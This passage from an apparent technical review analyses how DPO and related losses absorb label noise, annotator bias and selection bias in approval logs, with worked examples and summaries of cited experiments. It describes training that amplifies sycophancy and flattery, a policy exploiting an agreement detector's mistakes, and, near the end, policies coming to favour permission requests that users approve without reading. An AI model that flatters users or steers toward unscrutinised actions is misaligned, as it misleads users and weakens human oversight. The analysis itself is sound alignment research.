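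|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 69% | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Robust DPO | 80% | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 2017 formula | 80% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Conservative DPO shrinks the margin a second time, so it does not correct the flips, but it does keep the margin from growing too large. When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO widens the margin without limit, whereas conservative DPO stops at 2.2 and narrows any larger margin. Robust DPO's weight never falls below 0.125, so on such a pair it pushes harder than DPO and never stops. It also pushes harder in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, and works only because correct labels outnumber flipped ones across similar pairs.

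Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that the 2017 loss does not average out to the clean loss. Its minimum is still in the right place, though, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove for known flip rates in *When Human Preferences Flip*.

Even a perfect correction cannot restore the information lost to label errors. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for the same guarantee, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The developer also has to know ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation, and Chowdhury and colleagues chose their value by accuracy on held-out pairs.

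The first test of the losses used 10,000 pairs from a film-review task like the one in the DPO paper. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO's result on clean labels. Both corrections helped when applied to the separate reward model that PPO uses. With the same flipped labels, PPO's reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the robust one. On Anthropic's conversation data with no added flips, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate over the starting model's by 46% with DPO, 39% with conservative DPO and 51% with robust DPO.

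### When errors depend on the content

The film-review test matched robust DPO's assumption exactly, because every label had the same chance of being wrong. Xu and colleagues instead reversed the labels on pairs that a program selected using features such as response length. They trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses differ much more than in UltraFeedback. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the 2017 form of the loss but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

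| | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 10% flipped | 60% | 68% | 57% | 68% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | 64% | 67% | 58% | 70% |
| HH_Golden, 10% flipped | 34% | 57% | 83% | 89% |
| HH_Golden, 40% flipped | 27% | 49% | 54% | 79% |

Neither of the fixed-rate corrections, conservative DPO and robust DPO, was reliably better. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, the implicit rewards of DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO ranked 52%, 54% and 48% of clean test pairs correctly, which is close to guessing, while FA-DPO's ranked 71% correctly. FA-DPO had an advantage because its flip model was the same type as the program that flipped the labels, although FA-DPO's model used only the length features. With real labels, nobody knows which features predict the errors.

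### What bias does to the best policy

If people choose according to r + b, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the fitted reward gaps equal the gaps in r + b. DPO's derivation goes through unchanged with r + b in place of r. The ideal result, in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, is therefore

π_b(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( (r(x, y) + b(x, y)) / β ) / Z_b(x),

where Z_b(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the policy the developer wanted, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(b/β) and the total rescaled.

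Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the user and people prefer it 62% of the time. Then b is 0.5 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one. The reference policy gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the plain one 90%. Because the answers are equally good, the right policy would keep those shares.

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|
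| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

A small β turns a slight preference into near certainty. This is useful when the preference reflects quality, but the loss treats a preference that reflects bias in the same way. Bias can also outweigh quality. If the plain answer is better by 0.3, the right policy at β = 0.1 flatters less than 1% of the time. But the flattering answer still wins 55% of comparisons in the log, and the ideal DPO policy flatters 45% of the time.

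Real prompts have many possible answers, some flattering and some not. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general condition for a behaviour to become more common under the ideal policy than under the reference policy. For flattery, the average of exp(fitted reward/β) over the reference policy's flattering answers must exceed the average over its plain ones. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. A few high-reward answers can therefore matter more than the typical one. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are flattering. All plain answers have a fitted reward of 0, while nine in ten flattering answers have −0.5 and the rest have 0.4. Flattering answers have a lower average reward, and at β = 1 their share falls to 7%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 38%, because the policy moves towards the few flattering answers with a reward of 0.4.

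### More labels do not help

The standard error of the recorded 62% is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000. The extra labels reduce this random error but not the bias, so DPO fits the wrong rate more precisely.

Correcting for random flips increases the bias towards flattery. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 0.1, robust DPO treats the recorded 62% preference for flattering responses as a true preference of 65%, and at β = 0.1 the share of flattering responses rises from 94% to 98%. Conservative DPO instead lowers the share to 84%, but it does so by weakening every preference, including those that reflect quality.

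A bias can matter even if it affects only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labellers under strain, using illustrative figures because nobody has measured the effect. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes one response 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 53% and the fitted reward gap is 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the trained model's odds of giving that response rather than the other by 3.3. Shared working conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

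Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that the labels alone cannot reveal a bias that all annotators share. If the reward of every flattering response rises by c and every annotator's bias towards flattery falls by c, every predicted choice stays the same. In the example, people may prefer the flattering answer 62% of the time because its reward is higher by 0.5 or because they have a bias of 0.5 towards flattery. The policy should flatter 94% of the time under the first explanation and 10% of the time under the second. Held-out labels from the same source cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain the same bias and a policy scores better on them by learning it.

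Labels can show how biased annotators are relative to one another if the annotators judge some of the same pairs. In an approval log, users mostly judge answers to their own prompts, so even these differences in bias are hard to estimate without assuming that rewards on different prompts are related.

Ferrara and colleagues also introduced a known bias. They added a signature to the end of each response in UltraFeedback and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names by about 1 in log-odds. For a model with half a billion parameters, DPO raised the share of responses signed with a woman's name from 50% under the reference policy to 96%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 47% to 97%. A method that gives more weight to groups of annotators poorly served by the policy removed only 4–8% of this shift, because every group shared the bias.

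### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes a perfect optimum, which real training rarely reaches. If a run with β = 0.1 stops when the implicit reward gap is 0.25, halfway to its optimum of 0.5, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 12 instead of 148, and 58% of responses are flattering. A larger β also limits the increase. Stopping early and raising β also weaken what the policy learns about quality, so they reduce the harm without separating bias from preference.

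Limited capacity may help or hurt, depending on the bias. A network with the limits that Gopalan and colleagues studied may be unable to represent a bias that depends on subtle features of a prompt. But a bias towards something simple is easy to represent, and in the Pythia experiments the more constrained models relied more on length. Stopping training early could therefore leave a policy that has learned the simple bias but not yet the subtler preference.

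The best evidence that the formula can overpredict comes from Ferrara and colleagues' test on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. In its labels, much longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting won by almost the same margin, 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. By the formula, a bias of 0.98 should have raised that share to 79% even at β = 1.

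Part of the 0.98 may be a preference for something that tends to accompany Markdown, such as length, which the researchers held constant when measuring the share. Still, the policy had learned something about formatting. Its implicit reward predicted held-out labels 6.6 percentage points more accurately when the two responses differed in formatting than when they did not. As in the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, the implicit reward had learned a preference that hardly showed in the policy's outputs.

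### What a separate reward model still allows

Changing from DPO to RLHF does not remove the bias, because both have the same ideal optimum. With enough labels, a flexible reward model learns r + b, apart from a constant for each prompt, and the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty is π_b. Shapira and colleagues analyse RLHF in this limit and warn that finite data, limited capacity and over-optimisation may change the result in practice.

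A separate reward model lets a developer look for the bias before training a policy. In the example, the developer could write plain and flattering versions of the same answer and find that the model scores the flattering ones 0.5 higher. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 from the scores of flattering answers would restore the right optimum. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind for agreement with a user's false beliefs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that such corrections normally act on a reward before optimisation, when DPO does not yet have one.

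*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the two approaches by training the policy to match the scores of explicit reward models. The method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. Since a perfectly fitted reward model would contain the same bias, the gain must come from imperfections in real training or from how the method uses its reward models.

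DPO can also correct a bias without a reward model, if the developer can say what the bias favours. Ferrara and colleagues change the loss to

−ln σ( u + θ × d ),

where d is 1 if only the chosen response has the suspect attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it and 0 otherwise. Training fits the bias θ together with the policy. In the example, suppose θ has reached 0.5 while the policy still equals the reference. The 62% of labels that favour flattery each have a weight of 0.38, and the 38% that favour the plain answer each have a weight of 0.62. The two pushes cancel, so the flattering share stays at 10%.

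This removed 81–95% of the planted shifts and about half of the lengthening on MultiPref. The proof that labels cannot separate a shared bias from quality still applies. Training starts from the reference policy with θ at 0, so θ absorbs most of the shared preference and the policy roughly keeps the reference's tendencies, good or bad. A developer who declares length a bias will also remove some length that readers found useful.

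A program must also be able to detect the attribute, which is easy for length and hard for flattery. If nobody declares an attribute, the bias linked to it stays in the policy. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another, an effect that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes as redirecting the pressure of optimisation. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length penalty for DPO at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%.

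## Who and what gets into the log

Label bias can arise even if everyone who clicks judges honestly, because most users never click and nobody can judge a response the system did not offer. Whether these gaps bias the trained policy depends on what causes them.

Some gaps in the log are harmless. Suppose users rate one in ten answers about programming and one in a hundred about cooking, whether or not they like them. The log then has few records about cooking, but each answer's share of approvals is still right on average. The same is true whenever a record's chance of entering the log depends only on the prompt and the responses shown. With enough records, a model that can express the right preferences will learn them, which statisticians call consistency. The gaps can still distort a model that cannot express those preferences, because the pairs that appear most often influence its fit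 the most.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor extension that shows programmers two code completions from different models. The programmer accepts one or keeps typing. In three months the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users and collected 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions. People voted less often when the completions took longer to appear. The extension waits until both are ready before showing either, so a delay reduces the number of votes without favouring either completion.

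Leaving out the cases where the programmer kept typing can also be harmless. If we give that option its own reward r₀ and extend the Bradley–Terry formula to three options, as Ziegler and colleagues did for four, the probability of accepting A is exp(r(A)) divided by exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r₀). The probability of accepting B has the same denominator, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(r(A) − r(B)) whatever r₀ is, the same as with two options.

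### When clicking depends on the verdict

Let ρ(y) be the rate at which satisfied users click on response y, divided by the rate at which dissatisfied users do. If a share q of users like the response, the odds of approval in the log are

q / (1 − q) × ρ(y).

The log-odds are therefore off by ln ρ(y). For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the bias in the recorded preference for y is

b = ln ρ(y) − ln ρ(y′).

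If ρ is the same for both responses, b is 0, and DPO will still learn the right preference even if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click as satisfied ones. KTO is more vulnerable to this difference in click rates. If ρ is 1/3 everywhere, a response that 70% of users like has 44% approval in the log, and KTO with equal weights makes it less probable.

DPO goes wrong when ρ varies between responses. Suppose 1,000 users see a warm answer to a question, 1,000 others see a plain one, and 70% of each group are satisfied. The warm tone makes satisfied users more willing to click and dissatisfied users less willing.

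| | Warm answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 300 |
| Share of satisfied users who click | 10% | 5% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who click | 10% | 15% |
| ρ | 1 | 1/3 |
| Thumbs up | 70 | 35 |
| Thumbs down | 30 | 45 |

Pairing each approval of one answer with each rejection of the other gives 70 × 45 = 3,150 pairs in which the warm answer wins and 35 × 30 = 1,050 in which the plain one wins. The warm answer therefore wins 75% of the pairs, although users like the two equally. This makes b equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula for the biased optimum then gives an ideal DPO policy that triples the odds of the warm answer at β = 1 and multiplies them by about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

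Evidence on the size of ρ is thin. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which feedback suggested 34% satisfaction, while an estimate corrected for selection put it at 83%. If a single ratio explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have been more than nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. But the 83% depends on the correction method, and an overall ratio does not show how ρ differs between two answers to one prompt.

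The log does not determine ρ. The plain answer's 35 approvals and 45 rejections fit 70% satisfaction if satisfied users click 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 15%. They fit 44% satisfaction equally well if everyone clicks 8% of the time, or 30% satisfaction if satisfied users click more often than dissatisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as having two equations for three unknowns.

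To fill the gap, they assume that about 7% of satisfied users click a feedback button and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. They tested the method on simulated feedback for about 10,000 UltraFeedback responses, 62% of which counted as good. Dissatisfied users in the simulation were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The raw feedback suggested that 26% of the responses were good, while the corrected estimate was 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. The test somewhat favoured the method, because satisfied users in the simulation clicked 7% of the time on average, exactly as assumed. When they made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to click, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5.

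In the main test, a model that assumed equal click rates was off by 26 points, yet it predicted held-out feedback almost as well as the corrected model. Accuracy on the log therefore does not show whether a correction has worked. The method also estimates only one ratio per topic, which does not help DPO, because a ratio shared by every response to a prompt cancels out when DPO compares a pair. DPO needs an estimate of how ρ differs between the responses.

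### Asking the people who stayed silent

The most direct remedy is to pay for judgements on a random sample of cases where the user did not click. In the example, 920 users saw the plain answer and did not click, and 665 of them liked it. An audit would therefore find about 72% satisfied, and adding the users who clicked would bring the overall figure back to 70%. The developer could then work out the click rates of 5% and 15% and apply the same ratio to other plain answers, if users react to those in the same way.

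A useful audit does not have to be large, but it needs more than a few dozen cases. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in b changes the odds of one answer against the other by a factor of 2.7. Reducing the standard error of b to 0.1 in this example takes roughly 800 audited cases for each kind of answer.

The audit also has to recover the verdict the user would have given. A hired labeller may not know what the user wanted. Asking the users avoids this problem, but if only some reply, the replies may be selective too. An audit too small to train on can still serve as a check. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing any corrected estimate with the average of a small labelled set and treating the difference as the remaining bias.

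### Silence counted as rejection

Some products record only positive acts, such as copying an answer, so a missing record does not necessarily mean the user rejected the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy a conversational reply, even one they enjoyed.

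The same thing can happen within one prompt. Suppose someone asks how to total a column in a spreadsheet. One answer gives a formula to paste, and the other explains which menu to use. 70% of users like each answer. If satisfied users copy the formula half the time and the explanation 5% of the time, the approval rates in the log are 35% and 3.5%. In pairs of one copied and one uncopied answer, the formula is the copied one 94% of the time. A model trained on these pairs with DPO would learn to favour text that people can paste.

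Wang and colleagues train one network to predict whether the user liked a response and another to predict whether the user was inclined to act. A copied response counts as liked. For an uncopied response, the method calculates the probability that the user liked it but did not act. If the networks predict a 70% chance of liking and a 50% chance of acting, users copy 35% of such responses, like another 35% without copying them, and dislike the remaining 30%. Training then counts an uncopied response as 54% liked (35/65) and 46% disliked.

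They prove that this gives an unbiased loss if the calculated probabilities are right. The copying rate alone cannot guarantee that they are, because a rate of 35% also fits a 50% chance of liking and a 70% chance of acting. The two networks are also interchangeable in the loss, so something other than the log has to determine which one learns the preference.

The method nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They hid the labels of three preference datasets, simulated users copying responses, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. Models trained by treating silence as rejection explained 12%, 15% and 55%, while models trained with their method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The advantage shrank as the share of satisfied users who copied responses rose. Simulated users never copied a response they disliked, but real users may copy a bad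 answer to fix it.

### What the old system offered

A log can contain approvals only of responses the system showed. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jazz lover whose music service recommends only pop. The log contains no sign of the listener's interest in jazz, because they never had the chance to show it. For a language model, the result is the coverage problem described earlier.

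Filters narrow the log further. The company that Jiang and colleagues studied already filtered its code suggestions, and the researchers built a more accurate filter to hide suggestions that the developer would probably reject. The developer's past acceptance rate is one of the new filter's strongest inputs, so a log collected with this filter running would overrepresent people who accept readily. The log would also contain no evidence about good suggestions that the filter wrongly hid.

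The remedy is to show some responses that the system would not normally choose. For each request, Copilot Arena draws two of its ten models at random, with every pair having some chance of appearing. It favours fast pairs, and this cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The same person judges both completions, so differences in leniency between people also don't affect the comparison.

To show random pairs, the system has to generate two responses, and some of them are worse than the one it would otherwise have shown. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025) note in *BPL* that showing items at random inevitably lowers user satisfaction in recommendation. Users also still choose whether to vote on a random pair. If people who prefer the longer completion vote twice as often as those who prefer the shorter one, the recorded odds in favour of the longer one are double the true odds.

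### Position

People also tend to choose whatever comes first. According to Zhang and colleagues, clicks in a ranked list can fall by more than half between the first and fifth places, even when the items are equally relevant. Copilot Arena randomises which completion appears on top so that neither model benefits overall from being on top.

Randomising the order turns this bias into random error, which weakens the recorded preference. Suppose 40% of users accept the top completion without reading the other, and the remaining 60% compare them and prefer A 73% of the time. A then wins 64% of all votes (0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%).

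Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, dealt with this by keeping only the Copilot Arena records in which the programmer accepted the second completion. They reasoned that people might accept the first one without properly looking at the second. If they are right, this works even though it selects records by their outcome, because people who ignore the second completion never accept it, so only those who compared remain. Those who compared accept A in 73% of the cases where it comes second, and B in 27% of the cases where B does. Since each comes second equally often, A wins 73% of the remaining records. Only 30% of the original records remain.

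The filter overcorrects if people read both completions but still lean towards the first. Suppose being shown first adds 1 to a completion's log-odds of winning for every voter, and A's true advantage over B is also 1. Without the position effect, A would win 73% of the time. With it, A wins 69% of all votes, but 81% of the votes in which the second completion won. In that case it is better to keep every record and fit the position effect together with the policy, as Ferrara and colleagues did for length and formatting. Both approaches require the order to be random. If a product always puts its best guess first, nobody can tell from the log how much of the first completion's success is due to its position.

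### Common causes

The same trait, such as expertise, can affect both which response a user sees and how they judge it. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of beginners and experts, and beginners approve 80% of answers while experts approve 40%. Each group finds a tutorial and a short answer to the same question equally good, but the system shows the tutorial to 80% of beginners and 20% of experts, and the short answer to the rest. The tutorial's approval rate is then 72% and the short answer's is 48%. In pairs with one approval and one rejection, the tutorial wins 74% of the time.

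Something similar may have happened in the data from Jiang and colleagues. Accepted suggestions came disproportionately from older versions of the editor, although newer versions generally had newer models. The older models may have suited the work better, or people who put off updates may accept suggestions more readily. In the second case, training on the log would wrongly favour the older models' style.

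If the log records which users are beginners, the developer can compare the two answers within each group, where they tie, and average the results, weighted by group size. Propensity weighting gives the same result by weighting each record by 1/p, where the propensity p is the record's chance of being in the log. Beginners who saw the tutorial get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and experts who saw it get a weight of 5. With 1,000 users in each group, the tutorial's 640 approvals from beginners count as 800 and its 80 from experts count as 400, for a total of 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The same calculation gives 60% for the short answer.

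In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied this idea to film recommendation, where people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. A rating with propensity p enters the data with probability p and is given weight 1/p, so on average it counts once. In one test they took a complete table of ratings, revealed 5% of it and estimated the error of two sets of predictions. One set mistook some 1-star films for 5-star films, and the other mistook the same number of 4-star films for 5-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, reversing the order of the two sets, because low ratings were rarely revealed. The weighted averages matched the true errors.

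Weighting works only if every case has some chance of appearing, since no weight can make up for a response that nobody saw. It also makes estimates noisier, because a single record with a propensity of 0.001 counts as a thousand. Dividing by the sum of the weights often reduces this noise but adds a small bias. The developer also needs to know the propensities. A system that picks responses at random can record them, but where users decide what to rate, someone has to estimate them. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) finds that such estimates are often poorly calibrated and that correcting them reduces the bias.

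Ordinary propensity weighting does not correct the approval rates for the warm and plain answers. The right propensities for the plain answer are 5% for satisfied users and 15% for dissatisfied ones, but the log records only the overall click rate of 8%. Dividing both the 35 approvals and the 45 rejections by 0.08 leaves approval at 44%. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, weighting by each topic's click rate still left the estimate 25 points too low.

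Doubly robust methods add a second model, which predicts the verdict in every case. For a silent case, the estimate is the prediction m. For a recorded one with verdict v, it is

m + (v − m) / p̂,

where p̂ is the estimated propensity. If the true propensity is p, the average error is (m − v) × (1 − p/p̂). This is zero if either the prediction or the propensity is right, which is where the name comes from. If the model predicts 50% approval where the truth is 70%, and p̂ is twice as large as it should be, the estimate is 60%. *StableDR* (2022) describes extensions that use several models of each kind and need only one of them to be accurate.

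When clicking depends on the verdict, both models usually fail, because the prediction model is trained only on people who clicked and the propensity model is fitted without the verdicts of those who did not. Wang and colleagues tested both weighting and the doubly robust method. On one dataset, weighting explained 6% of the variation in the true labels and the doubly robust method 10%, compared with 12% for no correction. On the second, weighting barely changed the uncorrected figure of 15%, while the doubly robust method raised it to 23%. On the third, weighting raised the figure from 55% to 59%, but the doubly robust method lowered it to 50%. The versions they tested still counted silence as rejection, which probably explains much of the disappointing result.

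Kang and colleagues report that debiased recommenders predict ratings better for items shown at random but often much worse for items people choose in ordinary use. A developer who tests a corrected policy only against new records from the same log could therefore reject it even though the correction worked.

### Causal DPO

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustment for common causes to the DPO loss. The paper's graph of what influences what includes a common cause, u. In Anthropic's conversation data, u is the crowdworker's task (helpfulness or harmlessness), which affects both the prompt and the choice between replies. The other dataset has about 385,000 pairs of Reddit answers, with votes as the labels. There, u is the community (one of 18), which affects the question, the answers and the votes.

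The aim is to find out what people would choose if the prompt and responses had nothing to do with u:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(A preferred to B | x, u) × P(u), summed over all values of u.

In ordinary data, each u instead counts in proportion to how often it occurs with that prompt and pair. Suppose people prefer A 90% of the time when judging helpfulness and 20% when judging harmlessness, and 80% of the records for a prompt come from the helpfulness task. The recorded preference for A is then 76%. Le and colleagues weight the two tasks equally, which gives an adjusted preference of 55%.

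Their method, CDPO, inserts a value of u into the prompt, computes the DPO loss, repeats this for other values and averages the results. The values are both tasks for Anthropic's data and a sample of four communities for Reddit. Training time rises roughly in proportion to the number of values, from about an hour and a half for DPO to three hours for Anthropic's data and six for Reddit.

The published algorithm does not seem to make the adjustment. It trains on each recorded choice under every sampled value of u, including values under which nobody made that choice. In the example, it would attach the same 76% preference to both tasks, so a sufficiently flexible model would learn 76% for each, just as DPO does without the adjustment. A true adjustment requires knowing how people choose between the same two responses under each value of u. That is hard to learn from Reddit, where the votes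 on an answer come from the community in which it appeared.

CDPO improved most results. On three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than DPO, by 3 to 6 percentage points on Reddit and 1 to 3 on Anthropic's data. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so there were probably 256 test pairs, which would give each figure a standard error of about 3 points. When a language model compared the policies' answers with the datasets' chosen responses, CDPO's win rate was up to 2.2 points higher than DPO's in five of six cases. In the sixth, the largest model on Anthropic's data, CDPO won 57.5%, DPO 58.2% and β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β during training, 59.9%. The choice of judge sometimes mattered more than the method. For the largest model on Reddit, CDPO led DPO by half a point with the main judge and by 14 points with another.

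None of this shows that CDPO removed the effect of a common cause, because the same cause affects the held-out choices too. Training on the same pair with several contexts in the prompt may simply make the model less sensitive to wording.

Even a correct version would assume that u includes every common cause. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if an important one is missing. Approval logs rarely record a user's expertise, patience or deadline, any of which could affect both what they ask for and what they accept. Adjusting for every available variable is not safe either, because some, such as whether the conversation continued, are consequences of the response, and adjusting for them can create a false association. If the system chooses responses at random, nothing about the user can affect which ones they see, so the developer does not need a list of common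 causes.

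## What the approver can and cannot judge

An audit of silent users can complete the log, but it cannot correct wrong verdicts. People approve answers because they agree with them, and they also approve requests they have not read and work whose results they cannot see. Each of these practices adds a bias b that can differ between responses to the same prompt, and DPO then learns that bias.

### Agreement with the user

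People prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, according to a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that Shapira and colleagues cite. Their condition for flattery to spread, given earlier, comes from an exact formula for the change. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β again as the size of the KL penalty, the formula is

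share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where r is the fitted reward and Z is the average of exp(r/β). Both Z and the covariance refer to the reference policy's responses. The covariance equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀),

where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀, which is the earlier condition, but the size of the change also depends on p.

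Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost always corrects the user has a p(1 − p) close to zero, which leaves little to amplify. That protection is weak when β is small. With the earlier reward gap of 0.5 in favour of flattery, a model that agrees 1% of the time would end up agreeing 1.6% of the time at β = 1, but 60% at β = 0.1.

The mixed-pair bias statistic B links the reward to the labels. It is the average log-odds with which people prefer the agreeing response in pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, B equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones, and a positive B means that light training (a large β) increases agreement. Collecting prompts from people on both sides of a debate does not prevent this, because B can be positive for both sides,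 in which case the model learns to agree with whoever is asking.

B can be negative even if agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correcting one 60% of the time, and the other 10% each win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09. If all the correcting responses are equally good, agreement falls only when β is above about 10. Agreement rises at the much smaller values common in DPO, so B is a poor guide at those values.

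Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. In each prompt, the user either asked a factual question and added a guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged an earlier answer to one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

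Some of this tilt may come from style, since the two sets of instructions probably produced different tones and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. A few prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user suggests that the model's favourite colour is blue.

A second test used best-of-N sampling, with responses from a different model. Choosing from more candidates made the selected response more likely to agree on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others. A model trained with PPO also agreed more often than the model it started from, but this comparison covered only one pair of models.

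The penalty they derive is

λ = β × ln( m₁ / m₀ ), or 0 if m₁ is not larger than m₀.

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response keeps agreement at the reference policy's level. Of the policies that do this, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy RLHF would otherwise produce. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy already in the reference policy. It also requires a program to detect agreement, which is hard to do when users only imply their beliefs. A policy trained against such a program may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

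### When the person who asks also judges

Raters might favour agreement because they like supportive answers, whatever they believe themselves, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that data from people judging answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than data from independent labellers. They have not tested this, but it matters for approval logs, where the author of the prompt is nearly always the judge.

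Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it prefer the correction 80% of the time. Users who sincerely state the belief hold it, so the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons in the approval log. If one in five independent labellers shares the belief, the agreeing answer wins only 32% of the labellers' comparisons. The reward gap between the same two answers is then 1.4 in favour of agreement in the approval log and 0.75 in favour of correction in the labellers' data.

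The difference could be much smaller in practice. Hired labellers share many misconceptions with users, and they may reward a supportive tone as readily as users do. A user who needs working code or a correct tax return also has a stronger reason to want the truth than a labeller does. Having users and labellers judge the same pairs would be a fairly easy way to test the conjecture.

### Approval without reading

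When judging a permission request takes effort and users want to get on with the work, they may approve it without reading it carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the generated code before testing and shipping it.

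The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true level of care may be lower. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a permission system should not treat it as a stable preference. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts.

At a 93% approval rate, a single verdict carries at most 0.37 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if approvals and rejections were equally common. Most of this information comes from the rare rejections. Suppose users approve 80% of requests without reading them. When they do read, they approve action A 80% of the time and action B 50% of the time. The log then shows approval rates of 96% for A and 90% for B, which average 93%.

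Pairs built from this log still favour the better action. Among pairs with one approval and one rejection, A is the approved action 73% of the time, compared with 80% if everyone had read the requests. Every rejection came from someone who was paying attention, so uniform habitual approval mainly reduces the number of usable pairs, here to about a quarter. KTO with equal weights would do worse, because it would make both actions more likely.

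The main risk is that people read some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Suppose half of users read a clear command and 70% of those readers approve it, while only a tenth read an obscure script and 30% of those readers approve it. If everyone else approves without reading, the log shows 85% approval for the clear command and 93% for the script. Among pairs where one was approved and the other rejected, the script is the approved one 70% of the time, although people who read both would usually choose the clear command. Training on this log would favour the kinds of requests people tend not to read.

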